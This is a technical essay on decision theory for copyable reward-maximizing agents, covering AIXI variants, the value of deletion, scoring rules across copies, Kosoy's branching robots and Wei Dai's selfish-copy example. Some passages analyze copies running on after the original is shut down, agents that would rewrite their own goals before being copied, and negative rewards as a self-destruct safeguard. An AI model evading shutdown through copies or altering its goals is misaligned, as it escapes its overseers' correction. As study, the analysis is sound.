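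A single agent that faces a 50% risk of death ten times survives in only about one run in a thousand, so few agents acquire the false confidence. Copying, however, guarantees a survivor with a perfect record. Orseau's talk gives a human version in which a person goes to sleep in a gray room and a machine duplicates them. One copy wakes in a blue room with $100,000, and the other goes to a red room, where it is painlessly killed. After 1,000 nights of this, the only survivor remembers waking in the blue room every time. That memory would be the same however many copies had died, so it is no evidence of what will happen to the person who falls asleep tonight.

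Orseau takes the idea to its limit with a "universal environment". At each step it copies every agent, then shows 0 to one copy and 1 to the other. After ten steps there are 1,024 agents, one for each possible sequence of ten observations. Given enough steps, some agent has seen exactly what it would have seen in a game of chess. If the observations were coin tosses, any particular sequence of ten would have a probability of 1/1,024, but in the universal environment every sequence is certain to occur somewhere, so no observation can count against it. The possibility of being in this environment also doesn't affect the agent's choices, because the observations are the same whatever the agents do.

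### Identity from habit

The copy-centered and slot-centered agents also have learning versions, which start without knowing the environment. Orseau expects these versions to behave much like ordinary AIXI if they consider every computable environment, because their observations give them no information about slots or copies. To study a better-informed learner, he restricts the possible environments to those with copying and later deletion. The agent then knows the procedure and the rewards, but not which slots the copies go to.

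The slot numbers make no difference to the copy-centered learner, so it acts exactly like the copy-centered agent that knows everything. Orseau proves that if both actions give the same positive reward, and someone forces the static slot-centered learner to follow a fixed routine for long enough, it will keep following that routine forever. This holds whether the routine is to always teleport or to never teleport.

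The agent gives value only to worlds in which it has been in slot 1 all along. Suppose the technician makes it teleport at every step. In some candidate worlds, the rewarded copy stays in slot 1 and the doomed copy goes elsewhere. In others, one of the past teleportations would already have taken the agent out of slot 1, so those worlds no longer count. After enough steps, nearly all the remaining weight belongs to worlds where teleporting will always keep the agent in slot 1. In some of these, *not* teleporting would move it to slot 2, so stopping risks losing its slot and offers no extra reward.

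By then the agent may be in slot 40, but it never sees a slot number, so nothing corrects its assumption that it is still in slot 1. A static agent that knew the true environment would have refused the first teleportation. Orseau describes the result as an identity defined by habituation, and in his talk he suggests a way to test it on people. For 1,000 nights the left copy has gone to the blue room, and then the person learns that tonight the left copy will go to the red room and the right copy to the blue one. Someone who has come to identify with the left copy would refuse, while someone who counts both copies equally has no reason to care about the switch.

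Orseau's proof covers only the case where keeping and breaking the routine bring equal rewards. The agent then follows habit, but it might well risk breaking the routine for a much larger reward.

### What deletion is worth

In the experiment with later deletion, the refusals depend on the value of being deleted. None of the value functions has an explicit term for this, but a deleted agent adds nothing to the sums, so deletion counts as a reward of 0 at every later step. Whether that is bad depends on how 0 compares with the other rewards.

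Suppose again that γ is 0.9, *R* is 5 and *R′* is 1. The copy-centered agent refuses, because accepting every time is worth 5/1.1, or about 4.5, and staying is worth 10. Now subtract 2 from every reward. The copy in the new slot gets 3, the doomed original gets −2, and staying pays −1. Accepting every time is now worth

$$V_{\text{copy}}=\frac{\tfrac12(3)+\tfrac12(-2)}{1-0.45}\approx0.9$$

Staying is worth −1/0.1 = −10, so the agent accepts. This calculation is not in Orseau's papers, which assume that rewards are never negative, but it uses the same value function. The agent changes its mind once the amount subtracted exceeds two thirds:

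| Subtracted from every reward | Value of accepting every time | Value of staying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 10 | Stay |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 5 | Stay |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0 | Accept |
| 2 | 0.9 | −10 | Accept |

For an ordinary agent that never stops, subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change how policies rank, because it lowers the value of every policy by the same amount. Here the policies differ in how long they keep collecting rewards. With discounting, staying forever counts as 10 steps, while accepting every time counts as about 1.8, since half the weight goes each time to a copy that is about to disappear. Subtracting 2 from every reward lowers the value of the first policy by 20 and the second by about 3.6. Multiplying every reward by a positive number wouldn't change the ranking, because 0 would still be 0.

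Martin and colleagues found the same effect in agents without copies. They proved that dying is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever, even if nobody wrote such a state into the agent's model. If rewards can't be negative, AIMU avoids actions that lead to certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action when one is available.

Subtracting 2 also changes the choices of the slot-centered agents. Staying is now worth −10 to a dynamic slot-centered agent. If it accepts the copy, its slot receives a reward of −2 once and nothing afterward, and in the cut-and-paste experiment its slot loses nothing when it moves. The agent therefore leaves. When its program arrives in the next slot, it cares about that slot and leaves again. It gets a reward of 3 at every step, although it never moves to get that reward. Ordinary AIXI makes the same choices as before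 if experience has convinced it that teleporting is safe, because it sees no deletion to compare with its rewards.

Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a safety measure. An agent whose rewards all lie between −1 and 0 would destroy itself once it was intelligent enough to find a way, ideally before it became dangerous. Copying makes this less reliable. The slot-centered agent above "dies" in each slot as far as its goal is concerned, but its program keeps running. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) raises the related concern that copies on other machines might keep running after someone shuts down the original. A copy-centered agent with negative rewards would at least have a reason to end its copies too, because it counts their rewards.

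A designer could remove the effect by explicitly choosing a value for deletion. Wyeth and Hutter point out that if the missing probability in AIXI's beliefs stands for death, someone has to assign a utility to histories that end. They also offer an interpretation in which the missing probability stands for ignorance about what comes next, and the agent assumes the worst continuation that the possible rewards allow.

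The two interpretations can lead to opposite choices. In an example from the paper, an agent picks 1 or 2 at each step and gets that number as its reward, but each time it picks 2, there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step *t* has a weight of 2<sup>−*t*</sup>. If missing rewards count as 0, always picking 2 is worth 2/3 and always picking 1 is worth 1. The pessimistic rule instead counts each missing reward as 1, the lowest possible reward, which makes always picking 2 worth 4/3 and therefore the better policy.

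We can apply the pessimistic rule to the copy-centered agent by giving each step after deletion the lowest reward in the experiment. On the original scale, that reward is 0, so nothing changes. If we subtract 2 from the rewards, it becomes −2, and accepting every time is worth about −15.5, compared with −10 for staying. The agent refuses on both scales because the reward assigned after deletion now shifts with the others. But a robot that knows exactly when the environment will delete it is poorly described as ignorant, and Wyeth and Hutter say that their interpretation doesn't by itself justify pessimism. For such a robot, the value of deletion is better treated as part of the goal, which the designer has to specify along with the weights of the copies.

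The agent's choice depends on the size of the reward and on the reward scale, which also weakens the test that motivated Orseau's experiments. In his talk, he proposes that if a rational agent refuses a reward for undergoing a procedure, the procedure doesn't preserve its identity. But the copy-centered agent refuses a reward of 5, accepts a reward of 12, and would accept the first offer if we subtracted 2 from every reward. It counts the same copies with the same weights in all three cases, so we can't conclude from its refusal of the first offer that neither copy is the same agent.

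## Adding, averaging or sampling rewards across many copies

Orseau's copy-centered agent splits a fixed weight among its copies at every step. A designer could instead score the whole population of copies by adding up their rewards, averaging them, or picking one late copy at random and scoring the rewards it remembers.

Let *N<sub>k</sub>* be the number of copies at step *k*, and let copy *j* receive the reward *r<sub>k</sub><sup>j</sup>* at that step. The sum and the average are

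$$\sum_k\gamma^k\sum_j r_k^{\,j}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_k\gamma^k\,\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_j r_k^{\,j}$$

The sampled score depends on a late step *n* at which someone picks the copy. Copies inherit memories, so a reward counts once for every descendant that its recipient has at step *n*. If that number is *D<sub>k</sub><sup>j</sup>*, the expected score is

$$\sum_{k\le n}\gamma^k\sum_j \frac{D_k^{\,j}}{N_n}\,r_k^{\,j}$$

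### The sum and the number of copies

Suppose the number of charging robots doubles at every step, starting from one, and each robot earns 1 per step. The discounted total is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,2^k = 1+2\gamma+4\gamma^2+\cdots$$

If γ is 0.4, each term is a fifth smaller than the one before and the total is 5. A single robot that never copied itself would get about 1.67. If γ is 0.5, every term is 1 and the total grows without limit. If γ is above 0.5, each term is larger than the one before.

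An infinite total is useless for making choices, because it would still be infinite if each robot earned 100 instead of 1, or if the robots wasted their first thousand steps. Slower copying can also make the total infinite. With γ = 0.99, population growth of slightly more than 1% per step is enough. *On the Reduction of Total-Cost and Average-Cost MDPs to Discounted MDPs* (2015) explains that we can treat a branching population like this as a single decision process whose discount factor may exceed one.

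Total costs can also be infinite. In *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Branching Markov Decision Processes*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2021) study a controller that adds up the costs of many entities that can each split into several others. In one example, a computing task takes 0.1 hours and has a 30% chance of producing two more tasks of the same kind. Its expected total time *x* satisfies *x* = 0.1 + 0.3 × 2*x*, so *x* is 0.25 hours. If the chance were 50% or more, the expected time would be infinite.

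Hahn and colleagues assume that the entities don't interact, which fits a population with practically unlimited resources. But robots need bodies and electricity, which are limited. If there is room for only 1,000 robots and each earns at most 1 per step, their total discounted reward can't exceed 1,000/(1 − γ). A robot that maximizes the sum still has a reason to fill every body, as long as each new copy adds more reward than it takes from the others. It would prefer eleven robots that earn 1 each to one robot that earns 10. Total utilitarianism can similarly favor a huge population with lives barely worth living over a small, happy one.

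### The average and the badly paid copy

Now suppose there are two robots, one earning 10 per step and the other earning 2.

| What happens | Rewards per step | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10, 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Both robots make a copy that earns the same | 10, 10, 2, 2 | 24 | 6 |
| Only the badly paid robot makes a copy | 10, 2, 2 | 14 | 4.67 |
| Someone deletes the badly paid robot | 10 | 10 | 10 |

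A robot that maximizes the average reward gains nothing from duplicating every robot. It wants the low-reward robot gone, even though that robot's reward is positive. It would keep that robot only if, without its help, the high-reward robot would receive less than the current average of 6.

The average is less sensitive than the sum to where the designer puts zero. If we subtract 5 from every reward, the robots get 5 and −3. Deleting the robot with the lower reward now raises the sum from 2 to 5, whereas before the subtraction it lowered the sum from 12 to 10. It raises the average by 4 in both cases. However, this holds only while at least one copy exists, because an empty population has no average reward and the designer would have to choose a value for it.

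### Copying after good luck

Suppose 100 robots enter a lottery, 50 of them each win a reward of 1, and there are no other rewards. Each winner could then make nine copies of itself, or someone could delete the losers.

| Score | Nobody copies | Each winner makes nine copies | Someone deletes the losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Average reward at the lottery | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
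| Reward that a random late robot remembers | 0.5 | 0.91 | 1 |

The reward arrives before the copying, so the copying can't affect the sum or the average. But it leaves 500 robots that remember winning and only 50 that remember losing. A robot scored by sampling has a reason to copy itself after good luck, even if the copies never earn anything. It also has a reason to want unlucky robots deleted. A robot that maximizes the average would want that only if those robots were going to earn less in the future.

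This strategy needs a population of robots, because if a single robot enters the lottery, its later copies either all remember winning or all remember losing. A random copy then remembers winning in half of all cases, however many copies the robot makes when it wins. If we instead pool the possible copies from both outcomes and count each equally, nine extra copies after a win give ten possible winners for every possible loser.

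Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the problem for people in *The Anthropic Trilemma*. Suppose someone buys a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning and arranges to run as a trillion copies for ten seconds if they win, after which the copies merge. On average there are a million winning copies for each loser, so it can seem that the buyer should expect to win. Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that the buyer should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. Yudkowsky points out that this breaks an ordinary rule for combining probabilities, because someone who has won after five seconds will almost certainly still have won ten seconds later.

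*Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* avoids the conclusion by dividing value among the copies. Two chocolate bars given to one of the trillion winners are then worth two bars divided by a million trillion, so the post's author would not give up one bar now for them. For a robot scored by sampling, Bostrom's two answers correspond to different choices of *n*. A sample taken while the trillion copies exist gives a different result from one taken after they merge.

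### Kosoy's branching robots

Vanessa Kosoy, who wrote *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* with Alexander Appel, studies sampled copies in a model that she calls an anthropic Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent in some state takes an action, and chance determines its next state. In Kosoy's version, one action can produce several successors, each with its own state:

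$$T: A\times S\to\Delta(\mathbb{N}^S)$$

*A* is the set of actions and *S* is the set of states. An element of ℕ<sup>*S*</sup> is a count of the successors in each state, and Δ means that *T* assigns a probability to each such count. Every successor inherits the original robot's memory. The score is the expected discounted reward in the history of a robot picked at random from a late population.

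Kosoy's main example has two states, *s*<sub>0</sub> and *s*<sub>1</sub>, and three actions:

- Action *c* is a fair toss. It gives the robot one successor, which is equally likely to be in either state.
- Action *a* turns a robot in *s*<sub>0</sub> into two robots in *s*<sub>0</sub>, and leaves a robot in *s*<sub>1</sub> as it is.
- Action *b* turns a robot in *s*<sub>1</sub> into two robots in *s*<sub>1</sub>, and leaves a robot in *s*<sub>0</sub> as it is.

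Suppose 100 robots start in *s*<sub>0</sub>, and the tosses come out evenly.

| | Robots alternate *c* and *a* | Robots alternate *c* and *b* |
|---|---|---|
| After the toss | 50 in *s*<sub>0</sub>, 50 in *s*<sub>1</sub> | 50 in *s*<sub>0</sub>, 50 in *s*<sub>1</sub> |
| After the doubling | 100 in *s*<sub>0</sub>, 50 in *s*<sub>1</sub> | 50 in *s*<sub>0</sub>, 100 in *s*<sub>1</sub> |
| Share that remembers tossing *s*<sub>0</sub> | 2/3 | 1/3 |

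The next toss again splits the 150 robots evenly, and the doubling happens in the same state as before. After many tosses, a typical robot remembers that *s*<sub>0</sub> followed two thirds of its tosses if the robots double in *s*<sub>0</sub>, and one third if they double in *s*<sub>1</sub>. The physical chance of *s*<sub>0</sub> is one half in both cases.

Now let every toss that leads to *s*<sub>0</sub> give a reward of 1, and let the robots choose only between *a* and *b* after each toss. Under either policy, their number grows by half in every round and the average reward at a toss is always 0.5, so the sum and the average are the same for both policies. The sampled score is higher if the robots double in *s*<sub>0</sub>, right after receiving a reward.

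### Why one ordinary hypothesis doesn't fit

Like AIXI, an ordinary Bayesian learner considers candidate environments that respect causality. The probability each one gives to the next percept can depend on past actions but not on future ones. Before the first toss, robots with either policy have the same history, and they all choose *c*, so an ordinary hypothesis must give *s*<sub>0</sub> the same probability for both. A probability of 2/3 fits the memories of late robots that double in *s*<sub>0</sub>, and 1/3 fits those of late robots that double in *s*<sub>1</sub>, but one hypothesis can't fit both.

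So the apparent chance of tossing *s*<sub>0</sub> depends on what the robots do after the toss. Kosoy compares this to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take just that box and decline an additional $1,000. The contents of the box seem to depend on a choice the agent hasn't made yet. With Kosoy's robots, the dependence appears without a predictor because their later copying affects which tosses the late population remembers.

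The sampling time can also matter when the robots have no choices. In an earlier example of Kosoy's, a robot in *s*<sub>0</sub> always moves to *s*<sub>1</sub>, and a robot in *s*<sub>1</sub> always has two successors, one in each state. If one robot starts in *s*<sub>0</sub>, the share of robots whose memories begin *s*<sub>0</sub>, *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>1</sub> is 1/2 at step 2, 2/3 at step 3, 3/5 at step 4 and 5/8 at step 5. An ordinary hypothesis has to give that sequence one fixed probability, so it can't match all of these figures.

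The share does settle down, at about 0.618. Kosoy first used this example to argue that no ordinary hypothesis would work, then realized that one does fit the late population. This holds whenever there are finitely many states, no choices, and a way to get from every state to every other. If *M*(*s*, *t*) is the expected number of successors in state *t* from one robot in state *s*, the apparent probability of moving from *s* to *t* is

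$$\frac{M(s,t)\,\eta_t}{\sum_{t'}M(s,t')\,\eta_{t'}}$$

Here η<sub>*t*</sub> measures how many descendants a robot in state *t* has in the long run. In this example, η is about 1.618 times as large for *s*<sub>1</sub> as for *s*<sub>0</sub>. A robot in *s*<sub>1</sub> therefore appears to stay there with probability 1.618/2.618, or about 0.618.

In *Supercritical multitype branching processes*, Georgii and Baake prove a theorem of this kind for growing populations in continuous time. If the population survives, the ancestors of almost every individual alive at a late time follow a random process with the same weighting by long-run descendants. *Critical multitype branching* (2025) extends their result about ancestors' states to the critical case, in which the population neither grows nor shrinks on average. These theorems don't cover agents that choose their actions. When the robots can choose,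 both η and the apparent probabilities depend on their policy.

An ordinary model of the whole population seems to work for a robot that already knows the rules. The model would include a fair toss and the rule for doubling, and it would correctly predict that two thirds of late robots remember *s*<sub>0</sub>, so the robot could use it to find the best policy. Kosoy's argument, however, concerns robots that have to learn by predicting their own percepts. A late robot that always doubles in *s*<sub>0</sub> has good evidence from its own history that the toss is biased, but its ordinary hypotheses can't connect this bias to its copying.

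Algorithms that learn the value of each action would probably miss the connection too, because they score an action by the rewards that follow it. The reward for reaching *s*<sub>0</sub> comes before the doubling, and doubling now doesn't change the outcome of the next toss, so the two actions get the same score. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a related result by Bell and colleagues. In environments that respond to an agent's policy, such algorithms can settle only on policies that look best once the environment has adapted to them, and these may not be the best policies available.

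### The infra-Bayesian proposal

Kosoy's proposed solution uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses are too simple to describe the world exactly. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, she explained that such an agent works with a set of probability distributions. It makes the choice with the best expected result in the worst case, as if an adversary picked the distribution. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, write the expected value of a quantity *f* under a set Ψ as

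$$\mathbb{E}_\Psi[f]=\min_{\mu\in\Psi}\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]$$

Suppose one charger always gives 0.4, while another gives 1 with some probability between 0.3 and 0.8, and 0 otherwise. An infra-Bayesian robot values the uncertain charger at 0.3 and chooses the reliable one. A Bayesian robot that considers every probability in the range equally likely values the uncertain charger at 0.55 and chooses it.

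For the branching robots, Kosoy calls the imagined adversary Murphy and proposes this hypothesis:

1. Murphy picks a step *n* and guesses the robot's policy up to that step.
2. A simulation runs the whole population under the guessed policy until step *n*, then picks one robot's history at random.
3. The robot receives the percepts in that history, one at a time.
4. If the robot ever acts differently from the guessed policy, or gets past step *n*, it receives the maximum reward of 1 from then on.

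Murphy wants the robot to do badly, so he has to guess its policy correctly and put *n* far in the future. The robot then sees what a random late robot with its policy would see. Two thirds of its tosses lead to *s*<sub>0</sub> if its policy is to double there, and one third if its policy is to double in *s*<sub>1</sub>. A single hypothesis now fits both populations. If the robot learns this hypothesis, it will choose to double in *s*<sub>0</sub>.

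The figures of 2/3 and 1/3 follow from simple arithmetic and are enough to show that one ordinary hypothesis can't fit late robots under every policy. The claims about learning are more tentative. Kosoy argues that the average robot will learn the infra-Bayesian hypothesis if it is learnable. In that case, if the robots are patient and the population is old enough, their average score should come close to the best value the hypothesis allows. She expects that value to equal the best average any policy could achieve, but has not verified this. She says only that ordinary Bayesian agents "most probably" can't learn such environments.

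Kosoy also expects her conclusions to hold for any fixed way of weighting the copies, and compares the weightings to frames of reference. Even if that is true, the choice of weights affects what the robots do. If every robot divides its weight equally among its successors, the weighted share that remembers *s*<sub>0</sub> returns to one half, and copying after good luck gains nothing.

Proofs and experiments support infra-Bayesian learning in simpler settings. Appel and Kosoy prove limits on how far an agent falls short of the best guaranteed reward while it is learning. In one case, the agent plays *T* episodes of *H* steps each, in a world with *S* states and *A* actions. Apart from logarithmic factors, its total shortfall grows no faster than

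$$H\sqrt{S^3AT}$$

The average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks toward zero. That case does not involve copying, and the algorithm is not computationally efficient. Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, which makes the best choice in Newcomb's problem. It handles only problems in which the state never changes, whereas Kosoy's robots move between states as they act.

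### Copies that serve one task

The choice of rule is easier when a designer copies an agent to get a particular job done, as with the wireless packets that Wolfe and colleagues study. If packet *i* splits into copies *j*, the summed costs and the best copy's success make up the two parts of its return:

$$G_c(t,i)=\sum_j\big[R_c(t,j)+\gamma G_c(t+1,j)\big],\qquad G_o(t,i)=\max_j\big[R_o(t,j)+\gamma G_o(t+1,j)\big]$$

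*R<sub>c</sub>* is the cost, which counts as a negative reward, and *R<sub>o</sub>* is the reward for success. Under this rule, more copies are not always better. Suppose success is worth 10, each copy costs 1.5, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*. Then *n* copies are worth 10(1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>) − 1.5*n*:

| Chance that one copy succeeds | One copy | Two copies | Three copies |
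|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | −1.1 | −1.8 |

A second copy is worth making only when the chance of success, *p*, is 0.4. If the designer added up the successes instead, each copy would be worth 10*p* − 1.5, so the agent would make as many copies as possible whenever *p* was 0.4 or 0.9, even though the sender needs only one to arrive.

The algorithm of Wolfe and colleagues learns the expected cost of each action separately and adds the costs. It can't treat success the same way, because the expected best of several results isn't the best of their expected values. Suppose one option always gives 100, and another gives a highly variable reward that averages 70. The better of two results averages 100 if both copies take the fixed option, about 104 if both take the variable one, and about 116 if they take one each. The algorithm therefore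 learns a value for every combination of actions at the point where the agent splits. After that, each copy tries to reach the goal without tracking the others.

The algorithm was tested in a grid with three bridges: one short and narrow, one long and wide, and one in between. The agent could send up to three copies. Each step carried a penalty, and noise in the form of random sideways moves could make a copy fall off. When each bridge could take only one copy, the agent sent a single copy if there was no noise. It generally sent more as noise increased and fewer as the penalty increased. When both were high, it went back to sending one copy, because even three could not reliably get across.

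The algorithm generally received more reward than the standard multi-agent method after 7,500 training episodes. The standard method must store which combination of actions the copies started with, so its experience is divided among many separate cases and it learns more slowly.

The agent also learned when to send its copies different ways. When several copies could cross the same bridge, it tended to send them over the short one, where each had an independent chance of falling. In another version, one randomly chosen bridge was broken in each episode, so every copy on it failed. The agent then spread its copies over at least two bridges, and at high noise it did up to 12 times better than the standard method.

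*General learned delegation by clones* (2026) trains a language model to start clones of itself, with the same weights, that work in parallel. The model learns to divide a limited amount of computation among the clones. The training uses one reward for the whole task, so no clone can get a higher reward by outdoing the others. This improved the trade-off between accuracy and computation on difficult mathematics problems and on questions that require combining facts from long texts.

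## After copying: conflict between copies and reasons to change goals

Copies of a reward maximizer that was built to run alone have no shared reward to keep them from competing. But if the original learns that someone is about to copy it, it may have a reason to change its goal first. Wei Dai gave a short example in the comments on *Where do selfish values come from?*.

### One unit or two

Suppose the technician will copy the charging robot overnight and offer one of the two copies a choice in the morning. The chooser can keep a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 2 to the other copy, which has no choice to make. The robot knows all this in the evening. If it is copy-centered and counts both copies' future rewards with weights of one half, its values are

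$$V(\text{keep})=\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot0=0.5,\qquad V(\text{give})=\tfrac12\cdot0+\tfrac12\cdot2=1$$

So it hopes the chooser will give. But once the chooser exists, it counts only rewards that it or its later copies will receive. The other robot is not one of those copies, so its weight has fallen from one half to zero. Keeping is now worth 1 and giving is worth 0, so the chooser keeps.

Dai concludes that an egoist would want to change itself into a different kind of agent before the copying. The change is worth 0.5 to the robot, or 0.45 if the reward arrives one step later and γ is 0.9. The robot would give up almost that much of tonight's charge to make the change.

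The weights don't have to be equal. If the chooser's weight is *w* and the other copy's is 1 − *w*, the robot in the evening prefers giving whenever *w* is below two thirds. Adding the two rewards gives 1 for keeping and 2 for giving, which leads to the same preference. But if the chooser could give only 0.8, the robot in the evening would also prefer keeping, and there would be no conflict.

### Three designs for a selfish agent

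Dai's post, from 2011, asks how a programmer could make an agent selfish, as a way of thinking about human selfishness. It describes three designs, which we can apply to the robots L and R:

| Design | What determines utility | After the copying |
|---|---|---|
| Perception-based | The agent's own percepts, as in AIXI | L counts only what arrives at L's input |
| Fixed description | The state of the world, using a detailed description of the agent that the programmer wrote in at the start | Both robots care about whoever fits the description |
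| Narrowing | The state of the world, counting everyone at first and then dropping anyone who hasn't made the same observations | L stops counting R when it reads the letter on its wall |

An agent is *reflectively consistent* if it would not choose to change how it makes decisions. Dai thinks the perception-based and narrowing designs fail this test. His original evidence was a thought experiment from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), in which an honest being that can predict people's choices tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, it asks you for $100. If the coin lands heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

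$$0.5\times(-100)+0.5\times10{,}000=4{,}950$$

dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying just costs $100. A perception-based agent then expects only a loss, and a narrowing agent has stopped counting anyone who saw heads. Both refuse, although before the toss both would have wanted to be agents that pay.

A fixed description doesn't solve this problem by itself. After tails, an agent whose utility function never changes could still reason that it can't get the $10,000 because the coin didn't land heads. Dai therefore pairs this design with updateless decision theory, in which an agent roughly follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. The Alignment Forum's page *Updateless Decision Theory* presents the theory as a remedy for dynamic inconsistency, or having conflicting desires at different times. The copying case is simpler because both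 copies are real. A chooser that counts both robots' rewards gives because 2 is more than 1, without considering how a coin might have landed.

Commenters disputed whether AIXI refuses to pay. Dai's argument used a simplified AIXI with only two candidate environments, one for heads and one for tails. Once it learns that the coin landed tails, it is certain that it is in the environment where paying only loses money. One reply was that the real AIXI considers many programs that fit what it has seen, and the ones that model the situation properly might lead it to pay. Another reply was that AIXI doesn't consider environments containing a being that computes AIXI's choices, such as a second AIXI.

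A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* raised a different problem, which is that a person might instead meet a being that gives $10,000 to people who would have refused. With these sums, paying is the better policy only if the chance of meeting the second being is below about 33%. Dai offered the copying case as an objection that might be easier to accept, and it avoids most of this problem because nobody has to predict the chooser's behavior and its value formula gives 1 and 0 directly.

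The narrowing design also shows that the timing of a change matters. Dai expects a narrowing AI to freeze its values, because an agent that kept those values would serve them better than one that went on narrowing. For the charging robot, the result depends on when this happens:

| When the robot freezes its goal | Whose rewards count afterward |
|---|---|
| Before it has observed anything | Everyone's |
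| The evening before the copying | Both copies' |
| After waking, before reading the letter | Both copies' |
| After L reads its letter | Only L's |

Dai points out that a person might instead decide the narrowing was a mistake and rewind their values to an earlier point. Someone who rewound past their first observation would no longer be selfish at all. He leaves open whether people should freeze their values, rewind them, or keep their inconsistent way of deciding.

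### Which agents have a reason to change

The argument applies only if a robot cares in the evening about something the chooser will ignore in the morning. This is often not true of slot-centered agents. In the example below, the old body is slot 1, the new body is slot 2, and every robot knows which slot it is in. Each pair of numbers gives the value of keeping, then the value of giving.

| Whose rewards the robot counts | Where the chooser is | Values in the evening | Values to the chooser |
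|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies', equally | Either slot | 0.5, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Slot 1's, permanently | Slot 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Slot 1's, permanently | Slot 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Those of the slot it is in | Slot 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Those of the slot it is in | Slot 2 | 0, 2 | 1, 0 |

A robot devoted permanently to slot 1 has no reason to change, because both copies will have the same goal as the original. A robot that cares about whichever slot it is in also has no reason to change if the chooser will be in slot 1.

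In the last row, by contrast, the robot in slot 1 wants its copy to hand over 2, but the copy will care about slot 2 and keep its 1. The robot that stays in slot 1 wants the same thing throughout, so no preference has reversed. Still, in the evening, the robot has a reason to write "slot 1" into its program before the technician copies it. The new copy would then work for the old body, whereas the copy-centered robot wants its copies to treat each other as equals.

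### What the robot would change into

The copy-centered robot has no reason to become an altruist. It would do best to keep its evening preferences and write them down in a form that copying doesn't alter:

$$U=\sum_k\gamma^k\sum_j w_k^{\,j}\,r_k^{\,j}$$

Here *j* ranges over the robots whose histories begin with the robot's history up to tonight, and *w<sub>k</sub><sup>j</sup>* is the weight it now gives to robot *j* at step *k*. Both copies will remember tonight, so they will agree about which robots these are. They will also rank worlds the same way. Neither will still be a reward maximizer, because each will give up reward at its own input for a larger reward at the other's.

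The weights must also account for later copying. If L splits in two, dividing its weight equally gives each of L's successors one quarter and leaves R with one half. The robot already ranks possible futures by these weights in the evening, so its new goal should use them too.

The new goal leaves out copies that already exist. Suppose the technician made a copy called E last week and will copy the robot again tonight. E's rewards don't count toward the robot's value this evening, so adding them to the goal could only reduce the rewards that do count. If a future chooser could either keep a reward of 1 or give E a reward of 10, the robot wants it to keep the 1. E has the same reason to leave the robot out if the technician copies E. A robot that changes its goal before its first copying therefore produces copies with a common goal. If it waits until after the first copying, the result may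 be two groups of copies with conflicting goals.

The change is easy in the evening because the technician will copy whatever program the robot has then, so one alteration reaches both copies. Afterward, L can alter only L. Suppose both robots are awake, the technician has yet to toss a coin to decide which of them will choose, and each can still adopt the shared goal. Their expected rewards, with L's first, are:

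| | R changes | R doesn't change |
|---|---|---|
| L changes | 1, 1 | 0, 1.5 |
| L doesn't change | 1.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Whatever R does, L gets 0.5 more by staying selfish, so the robots now face a prisoner's dilemma. Before the coin lands, both would still sign a binding agreement to change their goals together, which would raise each one's expected reward from 0.5 to 1. After it lands, the chooser would no longer sign it.

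The robot could also make a selfish chooser give. *Counterfactual Mugging* mentions a contract with a third party under which a person loses $1,000 for refusing to pay. The robot could ask the technician to fine a chooser more than 1 for keeping. Or the technician could wire both inputs to the pooled average, so that keeping would bring each copy 0.5 and giving would bring each copy 1. But a fine covers only choices somebody foresaw, and a selfish copy would still rewire a pooled input if it could. A robot with the new goal has no general reason to undo the pooling, though it would still set both inputs to their maximum.

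### Whether the chooser makes a mistake

Dai still regarded this as an open problem in 2023. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he writes that updateless decision theory avoids the inconsistency only by assuming an agent without indexical values, though people seem to have them.

Kosoy replied that committing in advance to caring about one's copies is always sensible, and that not doing so is irrational. She compared the conflict between copies to hyperbolic discounting, a common model of human impatience. In one version, a payment's value is its size divided by the number of weeks until it arrives. Consider a choice between $100 on one date and $200 a week later. A year before the first date, the $200 looks nearly twice as good, but half a week before it, the $100 looks better. So a person's earlier and later selves disagree about whether to wait. Kosoy expects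 rational agents to settle both kinds of conflict through internal negotiation.

That seems right for the robot in the evening, which can impose a settlement on both copies. It is less convincing for the chooser in the morning, because the other copy has nothing to offer in return for the 2.

DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, doubts that rationality requires a person's earlier and later selves to agree. He draws on time-slice rationality, the idea that a person at different times is not one unified decision-maker. On this view, the robot would be right to change its goal in the evening, and if it couldn't, the chooser would be right to keep the 1. This fits the case well, since Dai's argument gives the robot a reason to change its goal before the copying without assuming that a selfish chooser is irrational.

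Someone who wants to predict the robot's behavior can therefore ask whether its goal will last, without settling the dispute about rationality. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines when agents maintain their properties over time, which it calls tiling. Copy-centered reward maximization doesn't seem to tile if the agent can rewrite itself and expects to face choices like Dai's.

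### When both copies have a choice

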